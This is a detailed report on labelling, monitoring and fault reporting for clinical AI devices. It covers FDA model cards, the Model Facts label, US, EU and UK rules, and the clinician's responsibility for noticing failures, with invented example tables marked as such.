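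The FDA also filled in a card for an imaginary tool that screens for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart muscle, from a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG). Much of the card would help a doctor, including the version and release date, the sensitivity (84%) and specificity (83%), and a reminder that a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient.

Other useful facts are hard to find. The indications cover patients over 22 and do not mention pacemakers, but the manufacturer excluded people with pacemakers from its validation study. A doctor would learn this only from the last item in a list of exclusion criteria. If the tool gave a strange result for a patient with a pacemaker, the doctor might well report a malfunction without realising that nobody had tested the tool on such patients.

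The card also gives a positive predictive value of 55.3% without stating that 20% of the patients in the validation study had the disease. At a clinic where 2% have it, only about 9% of positive results would be right even if the tool were working as intended. FDA's longer summary of the same tool is clearer because it reports that out of 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, the tool correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136. A clinic could adjust those counts for the disease rate among its own patients.

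The card describes only one gap in the data, which is that people under 40 made up 10% of participants, or about 2,500 of the 25,000 patients in the validation study. It leaves out a far more serious gap, as only about 75 patients were Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders.

There is no field for the share of inputs the tool rejects, although it rejects poor ECGs. Elsewhere in the draft, FDA warns that rejected inputs may include the difficult cases, and recommends calculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong. If the tool rejected 5% of the ECGs from patients with Disease X, counting those as errors would give a sensitivity of about 80%.

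The imaginary manufacturer's software recalculates the tool's performance every six months and emails the company and the site administrator if it is outside the expected range. The doctors who use the tool do not get the email. Because the checks are six months apart, doctors may also rely on a faulty tool for months before anyone is alerted.

### The Model Facts label

The Model Facts label began with a question about misuse. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimated, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. It was meant to help doctors start conversations about the goals of care and involve palliative care early, but someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

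The one-page fact sheet in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* warns doctors not to use the mortality model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment. The warning guards against a danger that was not obvious. An earlier model had learned that patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used that model to allocate beds could have withheld the treatment that lowered those patients' risk. Conversations with users revealed the need for such a sheet, which suggests that developers working alone may not foresee how people will misuse a model.

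Sendak and colleagues developed the idea into a label modelled on product information for food and drugs. The one-page label gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, how it calculates the score, how well it performs, directions, warnings and links to more detail. Their example label, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in settings where nobody has evaluated it, or in intensive care without further evaluation. A nurse can check each of these conditions against the patient.

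Each hospital would have its own label with its own results, much as hospitals keep local figures on which antibiotics work against which bacteria. Local labels suit tools such as the updated Epic sepsis model, whose normal performance differed greatly between health systems. However, they cost more than a card that the manufacturer writes once, and a small hospital may have too few cases to calculate reliable figures.

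Sendak and colleagues argue that the AUC does not help someone responding to an alert decide what to do, yet their example label includes it. They did not intend hospitals to adopt the label as it stood, and called for rigorous testing. They also left open how a clinician would see the label when the model's output arrives as a text message.

The label has since gained more fields. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), a blank template, has spaces for the date of the last update, the time of prediction, and where and when the training data came from. It also has the developer's phone number and email address, which the FDA's card lacks, so a clinician who suspects a fault can contact someone without first finding out who made the model. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, users of Duke's own sepsis tool could also send written feedback through its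 web application.

### What clinicians say they need

Mingels and colleagues showed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands a model card, a Model Facts label and a TRIPOD-AI checklist for the same model. TRIPOD-AI is a standard for reporting prediction models in journals. Participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label most and the model card least, though several wanted details that only the TRIPOD-AI checklist had.

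Most participants wanted clinicians to be able to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients at stage N1 would suit a patient at N2. The N stage measures how far a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Clinicians also wanted to know how many patients the training data covered and which groups it left out, such as pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30.

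These details help a doctor recognise an out-of-scope patient. Details about the test patients are more useful than details about the training patients for telling a fault from an expected error, because the performance figures come from the test. A large training set makes a good model more likely, but a good result on a large test set is better evidence of one.

The clinicians had trouble with the AUC. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for a particular question. Another could work out what such measures meant but couldn't tell whether a given value was good. They preferred sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, or counts of false positives and false negatives, all of which a hospital can compare with its own records. Some of the experts also wanted each patient's prediction to come with a measure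 of its uncertainty.

The experts complained that limitations were written vaguely. Stating exactly when the system errs and in which direction would largely solve this. Both groups also wanted active warnings in the software, but the clinicians disagreed about pop-ups and about whether the software should block predictions for unsuitable patients.

Participants also wanted information in layers, with a summary on the screen and the rest available on request. In the European study by Goerss and colleagues, a urologist similarly asked for a "More Information" button for times when a result seemed doubtful. This design is sensible, but a doctor has no reason to press the button when a wrong result looks plausible, so the first layer has to contain the information that would raise doubt.

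In the Dutch study, Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and eight took part. All eight worked in specialist or academic centres, and they were probably unusually interested in AI. They all saw the three documents in the same order, which may have affected their preferences. The interviews show what these clinicians would like to know, but nobody tested whether they would use the information correctly.

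The European study, part of the CAIDX project, had more participants but broader questions. Between November 2023 and April 2024, researchers interviewed 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including doctors, managers, IT staff and developers. The main analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, Germany, which partners elsewhere compared with their own. Doctors outnumbered nurses and therapists, and the researchers recruited many participants through their professional networks.

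Goerss and colleagues describe a dangerous gap in responsibility. Many doctors seemed to assume that the hospital or the manufacturer had checked the tool's reliability, while the researchers think that users must now do much of that checking themselves. The doctors' assumption is understandable, since nobody expects a radiologist to test a new scanner before reading its images. It becomes a problem if the hospital is relying on the radiologist to notice faults.

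The researchers also listed eight questions that users want vendors to answer. Those about a tool's purpose, accuracy, limitations and possible misuse are directly relevant to detecting faults. Another question is which features a model relied on for a particular result. The researchers suggest answering it with highlighted images and similar explanations, but the experiments on such explanations give little reason to expect them to expose errors, and FDA warns that poorly designed ones can seriously mislead users.

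### What manufacturers publish

Clinicians will often not find this information in public documents. Reviewers scored 1,012 of FDA's public summaries for devices authorised up to December 2024 on 17 characteristics of how the manufacturer had developed and tested the model. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Scores rose by 0.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23) after FDA published principles of good machine-learning practice in 2021, but a typical summary still omitted most of the 17 characteristics.

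Users may still have the information when a score is low, because the full instructions may contain it. A document can also score highly without being useful, since some details of a model's development are of no use on a ward. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail but little that outsiders can use to assess the device. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

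An audit found a similar imbalance in the documentation that Epic gives its customers. It compared the documents for 12 of the company's models with 220 items from published reporting guidelines. The documents usually included the items that guidelines request most often, but at least half of the documents lacked information on usefulness, reliability, transparency and fairness.

Some of the missing information may not exist. HealthDay (2026) reports that only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 were linked to registered prospective trials. A manufacturer without such a trial can report how the tool performed on old records but has less evidence of how well it works in everyday care.

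In January 2024, FDA scientists wrote that few AI products explained how their algorithms work in terms users could understand, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*. The scientists wanted manufacturers to design product information around its readers.

### Why information comes last

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard, puts risk controls in the same order as FDA's 2020 briefing: safe design, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, then information for safety, which includes training. Information comes last because it works only if people read it, remember it and act on it.

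A triage tool that skips scans with thick slices without alerting the user illustrates the order. A safe design would analyse every slice thickness that hospitals commonly use. A protective measure would mark the skipped scan "not analysed" in the reading queue. Providing information would mean stating the maximum slice thickness in the manual.

The order implies that a label is a poor substitute for a change the manufacturer could reasonably make to the software. The experiments on automation bias support this, because many people followed wrong advice even after a warning. On the completed card for the imaginary ECG tool, FDA lists four controls for the risks of wrong results and overreliance: clinical validation, software testing, tests with users, and labelling. The first three can reveal a problem, but labelling is the only one that gives doctors information, and it is in the weakest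 category of control. The list omits the tool's automatic check of ECG quality, which is a stronger control than labelling.

A manufacturer could answer that software changes need time and new tests, whereas it can send out a warning the same day. In that case, information is a reasonable stopgap. Clinicians will also always need information about expected errors, because no design eliminates them all. Even a protective measure needs some explanation, since some clinicians in the treatment experiment seem to have misread the message about withheld predictions.

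### Testing a label

A manufacturer that relies on information to control a risk should check that the information works. FDA recommends showing that users can both find it and apply it. A nurse might find the warning about early sepsis scores within seconds when asked to, yet still be reassured by a low score in the first hour. Asking nurses whether the label is clear would not reveal this mistake.

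A more informative test is to give users a series of cases and record what they do. For a tool for detecting brain bleeds, the series might contain the following.

| Type of case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Sound output | A flagged scan that shows a bleed | Read the scan promptly |
| Expected error | One subtle bleed without a flag | Diagnose the bleed, and log the miss |
| Out-of-scope use | A flag on a child's scan | Disregard the flag, and report that the tool received the scan |
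| Malfunction | Forty scans in a row without a flag, several with obvious bleeds | Stop relying on the tool, and report it |

Half the users would have the new label and half the existing one. A good label should lead more people to report the malfunction without reporting every missed bleed as a malfunction. Users' mistakes would also show what to rewrite. If many users acted on the flag for the child's scan, for instance, the label would need to show the age limit more prominently, or the software should enforce it.

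The test should resemble ordinary work, with the label where clinicians will normally find it, not on paper beside them, and with the usual interruptions and time for each case. If training is part of the plan, the test should take place some weeks after the training. For complex devices, the FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next.

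Testing a label with fifteen users is enough to discover common problems. If one user in five misunderstands a sentence, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the fifteen will. Comparing two labels takes many more users. A manufacturer would need about 80 for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share who recognise the malfunction.

Such tests seem to be rare. Several randomised trials have tested the "drug facts" boxes that inspired the Model Facts label, but Mingels and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the label itself had not been thoroughly tested. At one workshop, 24 participants from several fields understood an average of 65% of the documentation for a sepsis model. This measures comprehension, which is necessary for recognising a fault but not sufficient.

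### A summary for an invented triage tool

The summary below could appear beside the reading queue. The tool, the hospital and all the figures are invented.

| Heading | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Task | Moves head CT scans with a suspected bleed up the queue. A scan without a flag may still show a bleed. |
| Patients and scans | Adults aged 18 or over. CT without contrast, slices up to 5 mm, scanners 1 to 4. |
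| Normal month here | In 1,000 scans, about 130 flags, of which 34 are right. The tool misses about 6 of 40 bleeds. |
| Known weakness | A doubled skull outline means the patient moved. The tool then misses 30 bleeds in 100, not the usual 13. Read these scans at once. |
| Grey mark | The tool did not analyse this scan. |
| Settings | Version 3.2, threshold 0.40. Last change: 4 May 2026. |
| Call the imaging desk about | Any missed bleed, any flag on a child's scan, or two days without a flag. |

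The manufacturer can write the rows on the task, the patients and the weakness, but the hospital has to supply the monthly counts, the settings and the contact. If the hospital changes the threshold, it has to update the counts the same day.

The threshold for calling is two days without flags because a call after only one would often be a false alarm. With about 130 flags a month, spread evenly, chance alone would produce a day without flags about every eleven weeks. Two in a row would almost never happen by chance. Most missed bleeds are expected errors, but the radiologists report every one so that the imaging desk can count them.

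The summary leaves out the AUC, the architecture and the training data, which can go in a second layer. An emergency doctor reading an alert on a phone needs even less information. The alert could read "Suspected bleed. For queue order only. A radiologist has not yet read this scan."

If the tool had ten known weaknesses, the summary would be too long to read. The software could instead check each scan for signs of movement and show the warning only on scans that have them. Radiologists would then see the warning when they needed it, as participants did in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues.

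## Duties to inform, monitor and report

If a triage tool skips scans with thick slices, the law requires the manufacturer to document that. The law is much less definite about who must notice when a hospital's new scanner produces such scans, and who must tell the manufacturer if the tool still malfunctions. Several of the rules written with AI in mind are drafts, do not apply yet, or are about to lapse. The table shows the position at the end of November 2026.

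| Rule | Whom it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US device labelling rules (21 CFR Part 801) | Manufacturers | In force |
| US incident reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803) | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | In force |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Manufacturers | Draft, and not binding even when final |
| US rules on predictive tools in patient record software | Software developers | End on 28 December 2026 |
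| EU Medical Device Regulation, Annex I, section 23 | Manufacturers | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Manufacturers and hospitals | Adopted, but for medical devices not applicable before August 2028 |
| Purchasing guidelines and official guidance for clinicians | Hospitals and clinicians | Advice |

### American labelling law

US law normally requires a device to come with directions that a layperson can follow. A stroke triage tool counts as a prescription device because no directions would make it safe for a layperson to use. Its labelling must instead give licensed practitioners the indications and "any relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects, and precautions", so that they can use the device safely (21 CFR 801.109, eCFR text of June 2026). The same duty applies to material that the manufacturer distributes separately, if that material contains information on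 use.

A manufacturer may leave such information out of the package if practitioners commonly know it already. This exception is reasonable for a scalpel, but it should rarely apply to an AI tool, because no radiologist could learn in training that one particular model misses bleeds on blurred scans.

A model's known weakness is arguably a "relevant hazard", but Part 801 has no general requirement to state sensitivity, specificity or the alert threshold, or to describe the patients in the test. The separate regulation on triage software requires much of this information for triage tools. For other AI devices, the label's content depends on whether their class has a similar rule and on what FDA asks for during review.

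Two smaller provisions can help a clinician who suspects a fault. Labelling that gives information for use must carry the date of its latest revision, so a radiologist can tell whether the manual is older than the last software update. Stand-alone software must also display its unique device identifier, at start-up or through a menu command such as "About" (21 CFR 801.50). If the hospital downloaded the software, the identifier should include the version number. A doctor who sees only a flag in another supplier's worklist may have no such menu and would have to ask the imaging department for the identifier.

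The rule on the prominence of required label wording (21 CFR 801.15) was clearly written for physical packaging. One test is whether the wording appears on the part of the label that people see "under customary conditions of purchase", but the clinicians who read scans with a hospital's software seldom buy it themselves.

### FDA's unfinished guidance

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 applies these general duties to AI. FDA suggests that a manufacturer could meet the requirement for adequate directions by giving clear information about the model, its performance and how it fits into the device. Besides the limitations, input requirements and performance figures already described, FDA wants the labelling to state that the device uses AI and to explain what the output means and how far the device is meant to work by itself. The labelling should suit the reader's occupation and level of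 education.

In FDA's guidance, "should" means recommended. A manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law, even after the guidance is final. But an FDA reviewer may still ask for the recommended information, so many manufacturers will probably find it easier to supply it.

FDA had placed the final version of this guidance on the B-list of an earlier agenda, among the documents it would publish if resources allowed. Finalising it is now one of the top priorities in the agenda FDA published on 1 October 2026 for the next fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. A final version is therefore likely by the end of September 2027, but not certain, since one of the seven final documents on the priority list is left over from the previous year.

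The duty to disclose updates has a firmer basis. When FDA approves a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, the plan includes labelling or certain notification requirements for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Someone at the hospital should therefore hear about an update that raises the number of alerts, but the hospital decides whether to tell the nurse who answers them.

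Devices built on generative AI may need different monitoring, because the same input can produce different outputs and the manufacturer may have built on another company's model. FDA raised both points in a discussion paper in August 2026. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. The discussion paper sets no expectations for manufacturers, and FDA plans to draft guidance on the subject during the coming year.

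### The end of the label for predictive tools

Many predictive tools come with the patient record system, and FDA does not regulate all of them as devices. Another federal rule has covered them for almost two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme that certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

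Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to offer its users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

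ONC has now withdrawn both requirements. It proposed this in December 2025 and published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The final rule removes 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, instead of the 34 it had proposed. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule still removes all the source attribute requirements, along with risk management for predictive tools, when it takes effect on 28 December.

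ONC argues that developers will have more time for what hospitals need, and that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market. The Department of Health and Human Services expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Hospitals might also reasonably doubt that their nurses ever looked at a list of 31 attributes.

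Critics of the proposal replied that the work would shift to hospitals, which would have to check their software themselves and negotiate for functions they used to receive automatically, and that suppliers might charge extra for those functions. ONC answered that customers are probably paying for the functions already and may now be able to see the price of each. But ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices. A hospital may therefore pay as much as before and have to ask for information that used to come with the product.

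ONC's general argument for removing requirements is that well-established functions will survive without them. According to The Legal 500, ONC cites a survey in which 99% of hospitals had a certified record system in 2024. This is weak evidence that the source attributes would survive, because the survey counted systems and the attributes only became compulsory in 2025.

The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers that they may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws. A contract can replace the lost information, but only if the hospital asks for it. In 2025, Babic and colleagues cited ONC's rule as an example that FDA could follow for medical devices. FDA's draft includes an optional model card, whereas ONC has since narrowed its rule.

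### The European Union

EU law already requires manufacturers to state limitations. Under section 23 of Annex I to the Medical Device Regulation, the instructions for use must specify the device's performance characteristics and its intended purpose, including the indications, patients and users. If users need to know about risks that remain after the manufacturer has made the design as safe as it can, the instructions must present those risks as limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings.

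The item in section 23 that deals directly with faults requires the instructions to explain, where appropriate, what to do if the device malfunctions or if its performance changes in a way that may affect safety. The second condition suits AI well because it covers drift even when nobody would call it a malfunction. However, the item does not require the manufacturer to explain how a user would recognise the change, so a sentence telling radiologists to contact customer support might be enough.

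Manufacturers with a website must also publish the safety and performance information there and keep it up to date. Products certified under the older directive can follow the previous labelling rules until as late as the end of 2028. Most of the products in the audit by van Leeuwen and colleagues were certified under that directive.

The AI Act of 2024 adds three provisions that build on one another.

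- Article 13 makes the provider, normally the manufacturer, state in the instructions what accuracy users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it.
- Article 14(4)(a) makes the provider supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations. They must be able to monitor it, and to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".
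- Article 26(5) makes the deployer, such as a hospital, monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

Article 14 comes closer than any of the American rules to stating that people need to know a tool's limits to notice its faults. The US definition of a malfunction leaves open whether a sensitivity of 90% in a test is a claim about the device or only about the test. Article 13 would settle this, because the provider has to state the accuracy that users can expect. A hospital that measured 60% could then argue that the device fell short of what the provider had stated.

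The Act requires a hospital to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the monitoring depends on how detailed those instructions are. If they give one overall sensitivity and a vague remark about image quality, the hospital can comply fully and still miss a failure on one make of scanner.

The three articles apply to AI devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which include most diagnostic software. They were due to apply from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since July 2026, has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

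These duties may never apply to medical devices in this form. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would also move medical devices to another section of the AI Act's first annex. Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it makes further rules under the laws that govern those products.

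Those technical requirements include Articles 13 and 14, so the device rules could reintroduce the duties to state limitations and to make oversight possible. The requirements do not include Article 26, so the proposal would remove the hospital's duty to monitor and suspend unless lawmakers wrote a new one. Manufacturers fairly complain that they must satisfy two overlapping laws, but the hospital's duty to monitor does not overlap with the Medical Device Regulation, which contains no general duty for hospitals to monitor the devices they use.

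### Great Britain

In Great Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, AI with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, amended rules have required manufacturers to follow a plan for monitoring their devices after sale and to report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days at most. Clinicians can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

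In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that introduce health software to assess its clinical risks and keep a log of hazards. A trust that buys a triage tool ought to record the limit on slice thickness in that log.

### What to ask before buying

A hospital has most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. *To buy or not to buy* (Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues, 2021) presents the ECLAIR guidelines, a set of questions for buyers of radiology AI on matters such as the problem the product solves, its validation, the IT it needs and its costs. One question is how malfunctions and erroneous results will be dealt with, and a supplier can easily give a polite answer that commits it to nothing. The answers below are invented.

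| Question | Empty answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many errors should we expect? | "The AUC is 0.95." | Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use, with the number of cases |
| What will you tell us before an update? | "We improve our software continuously." | Two weeks' notice, and results for both versions on the same scans |
| Can we count the outputs ourselves? | "Reports are available on request." | A daily export of every scan received, with its score, flag and software version |
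| What happens when we report a fault? | "Our support team is here to help." | A named contact, a reply within two working days, and a copy of any report to the regulator |

American hospitals have a new reason to write such answers into their contracts, because federal rules will no longer require the source attributes. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to insist, but buying jointly with other hospitals would help. So would a standard clause that suppliers see often enough to accept without argument.

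### Official advice to clinicians

Australia offers unusually concrete official advice to clinicians. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) takes a clinician through what to do before, during and after using AI to interpret medical images.

Before using a tool, clinicians should get its intended use, instructions and risks from the developer or their own organisation. They should check that they are among the manufacturer's intended users and that the tool's training and test data match their patients and imaging equipment. They should also know when in the workflow they authorise the result, and how to recognise poor performance. During use, they should check that the patient and body part are the intended ones, and review every output. Afterwards, they should discuss the tool's performance with colleagues, raise any deterioration with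 their employer or the developer, and report adverse events and near misses to the regulator, following their organisation's procedures.

Most of this is sensible, and it gives clinicians good grounds for demanding information from their hospital. The advice on recognising poor performance is the weakest part. The Commission's examples are false positives and false negatives, but every diagnostic tool produces both when working normally. A radiologist who followed the advice literally would report expected errors as faults, or would soon give up reporting. The guidance does not suggest that clinicians ask for the normal error rate, or that anyone count the errors.

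The Commission also wants clinicians to tell patients about a tool's risks and limitations, and to discuss alternatives. This would be a good test of whether the manufacturer's documents explain those limitations well enough, because a radiologist who can't tell a patient when the software tends to be wrong is unlikely to notice its errors.

### When to stop using a tool

The Australian guidance does not specify when a clinician should stop using a deteriorating tool. Article 26(5) of the AI Act would require suspending use when there is reason to believe the tool presents a risk, but the hospital must still judge how much deterioration is too much, which depends heavily on the tool's role.

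At the hospital with 1,000 scans a month, where the triage tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 75%, the tool still moves 30 of the 40 diseased scans up the queue. If the hospital switches it off, all 40 stay in the normal order. A degraded triage tool may therefore be better than none while the manufacturer investigates, as long as the radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as ever.

With an autonomous tool, the same fall would mean that ten patients a month get a wrong all-clear instead of four, and nobody else would look at their images. That is a good reason to suspend the tool the same day. A tool that marks suspicious areas is in between. In the Nottingham mammography study, readers using the product found fewer of the cancers it missed than they had found unaided, so a product that starts to miss more could leave patients worse off than no product.

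Some failures justify stopping any tool immediately, such as results attached to the wrong patient or a string of obvious misses. A clinician can disregard an output at once, but usually can't switch off software that serves a whole department. The hospital needs to decide in advance who can switch it off at night and how staff will work without it. The hospital can also hide the flags and leave the software running in the background, so that the team keeps collecting the outputs the manufacturer needs to find the cause. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google software in a similar way, without letting it affect women's care.

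### Who must report

Formal reporting duties fall mostly on manufacturers.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur, normally within 30 days | Serious incidents, within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a serious public health threat |
| Hospital | Deaths, to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries, to the manufacturer, within 10 working days | No general duty in the device rules, though some countries, such as Germany, impose one on professional users |
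| Individual clinician | No federal duty | No duty in EU law, but member states must encourage reports |

In the US, a manufacturer has only five working days to report a problem if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals may report malfunctions that have injured nobody, but federal law doesn't require them to. A hospital whose triage tool missed ten bleeds last month instead of four could therefore lawfully tell no one, if no patient was seriously harmed. The manufacturer would have to report such a malfunction once it learned of it, but it may have no way to learn of it except from the hospital.

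When a patient has been seriously harmed, Part 803 gives the hospital ten days to report the event, starting when its medical staff become aware that it is reportable. A radiologist who doesn't connect a late diagnosis with the triage tool won't know to alert the hospital.

European manufacturers must also report trends, which suits AI better than reporting single events. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires them to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, or in expected side-effects, if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. This duty comes close to covering the statistical faults that Babic and colleagues complain the American system cannot register. But a manufacturer can find a trend only in the cases it hears about, so it will not find one if radiologists correct the tool's misses without reporting them.

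### What the reports contain

Reports in the FDA's database often lack the detail needed for an investigation. Babic and colleagues checked four basic fields in their 943 reports on AI devices and compared them with reports on medical devices in general.

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
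| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The second figure for AI devices may be too high, since the paper's counts (610 of 943) give 65%. The comparison is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because four of the 20 product codes account for 776 of the reports. One of the four is the Dario blood glucose monitor, which people use at home, and they may leave more fields blank than hospital staff do. Reports on every kind of device nearly always omit the location. This matters more to radiologists than the comparison does, because AI tools are more likely than most devices to work well in one hospital and badly in another.

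Manufacturers often can't obtain the information missing from a report. In one case, DarioHealth wrote that a customer had refused to go through the problem with its staff. In another, the customer did not respond to repeated attempts at contact.

The database also sorts events into only three types: malfunction, injury and death. About 91% of the reports on AI devices are classed as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Two are classed as deaths, and both concern Dario users whose families had told the company. One death turned out to be unrelated to the monitor. In the other case, the patient had many health problems and nothing indicated that the device was involved. Anyone who counted deaths in the database without reading the reports would therefore include two that were not linked to the monitor.

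### Why reports rarely show whether the AI was at fault

To attribute a patient's injury to an AI model, an investigator has to establish that the patient was harmed while the device was in use, that the device contributed to the harm, and that the model was the part of the device that failed. Reports usually establish only the first of these. In the HeartFlow case, only the manufacturer's own investigation revealed the analyst's mistake.

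A hospital must report when a device may have caused or contributed to a serious injury, and Part 803 provides that a report is not an admission that the device did so. The threshold is low because FDA would hear about problems far too late if reporters had to prove the cause first. A report is therefore a reason to investigate a device, but very weak evidence that the device caused harm.

The number of reports about a product is also poor evidence of its quality, partly because it doesn't give a rate of failure. Babic and colleagues point out that some products may appear often because their manufacturers are more conscientious about reporting. The microbe identification system could be worse than a rival with no reports, or its manufacturer could just be more diligent about reporting problems.

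Many user errors are recorded as malfunctions, which makes the data even harder to interpret because the database cannot record how the user and the software interacted.

Babic and colleagues suggest an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would make the database more accurate, but few investigations of software could finish within ten working days, and a delay could expose other patients to the same fault. It would be safer to report at once and add the investigator's findings later.

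### A report someone can investigate

Clinicians and hospitals can make the manufacturer's work much easier. The invented report below concerns the brain bleed tool whose on-screen summary gave about six missed bleeds a month as normal.

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 3.2, threshold 0.40, last changed 4 May | Whether the errors began with an update |
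| Input | Head CT without contrast, 5 mm slices, scanner 3, no sign of movement | Whether the scan met the stated requirements |
| Output | No flag, score 0.11, analysis complete | Whether the software misjudged the scan or skipped it |
| Setting | Emergency department at night, first read after 50 minutes | Whether the delay came from the tool or from staffing |
| Outcome | Large bleed, surgery two hours late, patient in intensive care | How serious the event was, and who must report it |
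| Recent count | 11 missed bleeds in 40 this month | Whether this goes beyond expected errors |

The last item is the most likely to be missing from a real report. A tool that is working normally would miss 11 or more of 40 bleeds by chance in about one month in 33. A count that high gives the manufacturer a far better reason to investigate than one missed bleed would, though it does not prove a fault.

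A radiologist can supply the setting and outcome from memory, but the score and the analysis log have to come from the system. These records may be deleted before a fault is recognised. Article 26(6) of the AI Act would make hospitals keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the platform in the FAMOS study kept raw data for only 30 days, so little would be left to examine if a fault took three months to recognise.

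### Whether these duties ask too much of clinicians

Doctors could fairly object that they are being blamed for other people's products, because once the manufacturer has listed a limitation in the manual and the hospital has bought the software, the radiologist is responsible for noticing when it fails. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care states that responsibility for detection, diagnosis and reporting remains with the clinician, who must check every output. Yet experiments on automation bias suggest that even very experienced radiologists will accept many wrong outputs, and an individual radiologist can hardly notice a moderate loss of sensitivity.

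One reply is that radiologists have always been responsible for the reports they sign, even when a mistake began with a blurred film or a colleague's misleading note. Patients need someone to be accountable for their diagnosis, and software can't be. This argument is persuasive for an individual scan, at least when the radiologist has time to read it properly.

The argument is much less persuasive for the tool's overall performance. Nobody expects a doctor who orders blood tests to discover that the laboratory's analyser reads 5% too low. The laboratory checks the analyser every day against samples with known values. A triage tool that misses ten bleeds a month instead of four is a similar problem, and a hospital that relies on its radiologists to notice has in effect decided not to check the tool's performance.

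A second reply is that the enforceable duties fall mostly on providers and hospitals, which is a fair division of labour in principle. Neither the US nor the EU requires individual clinicians to report AI faults. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make a system's limitations understandable, and Article 26(2) requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

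The European duties are at least 20 months away and may never bind hospitals that use medical devices, while the advice to clinicians applies now. That advice also has some legal weight, because a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent may well consider official guidance to doctors. ONC's decision worsens the imbalance in the US, where clinicians will have the same responsibility for acting on a sepsis alert but less assurance of learning its known limits.

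The objection is therefore right about monitoring and mostly wrong about diagnosis. A radiologist can reasonably be blamed for disregarding an obvious bleed just because the software did not flag it. But it would be unreasonable to blame the radiologist for not knowing that the tool's misses had doubled across the department, unless the hospital had provided the monthly count, time to review it, and the authority to have the software switched off.

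## Language models used without a medical intended use

The duties to inform, monitor and report apply to medical devices. A general chatbot is probably not a medical device, even when a doctor asks it about a drug interaction, because its supplier may never have offered it for medical use. Some medical question-answering services and note-writing tools also fall outside device law.

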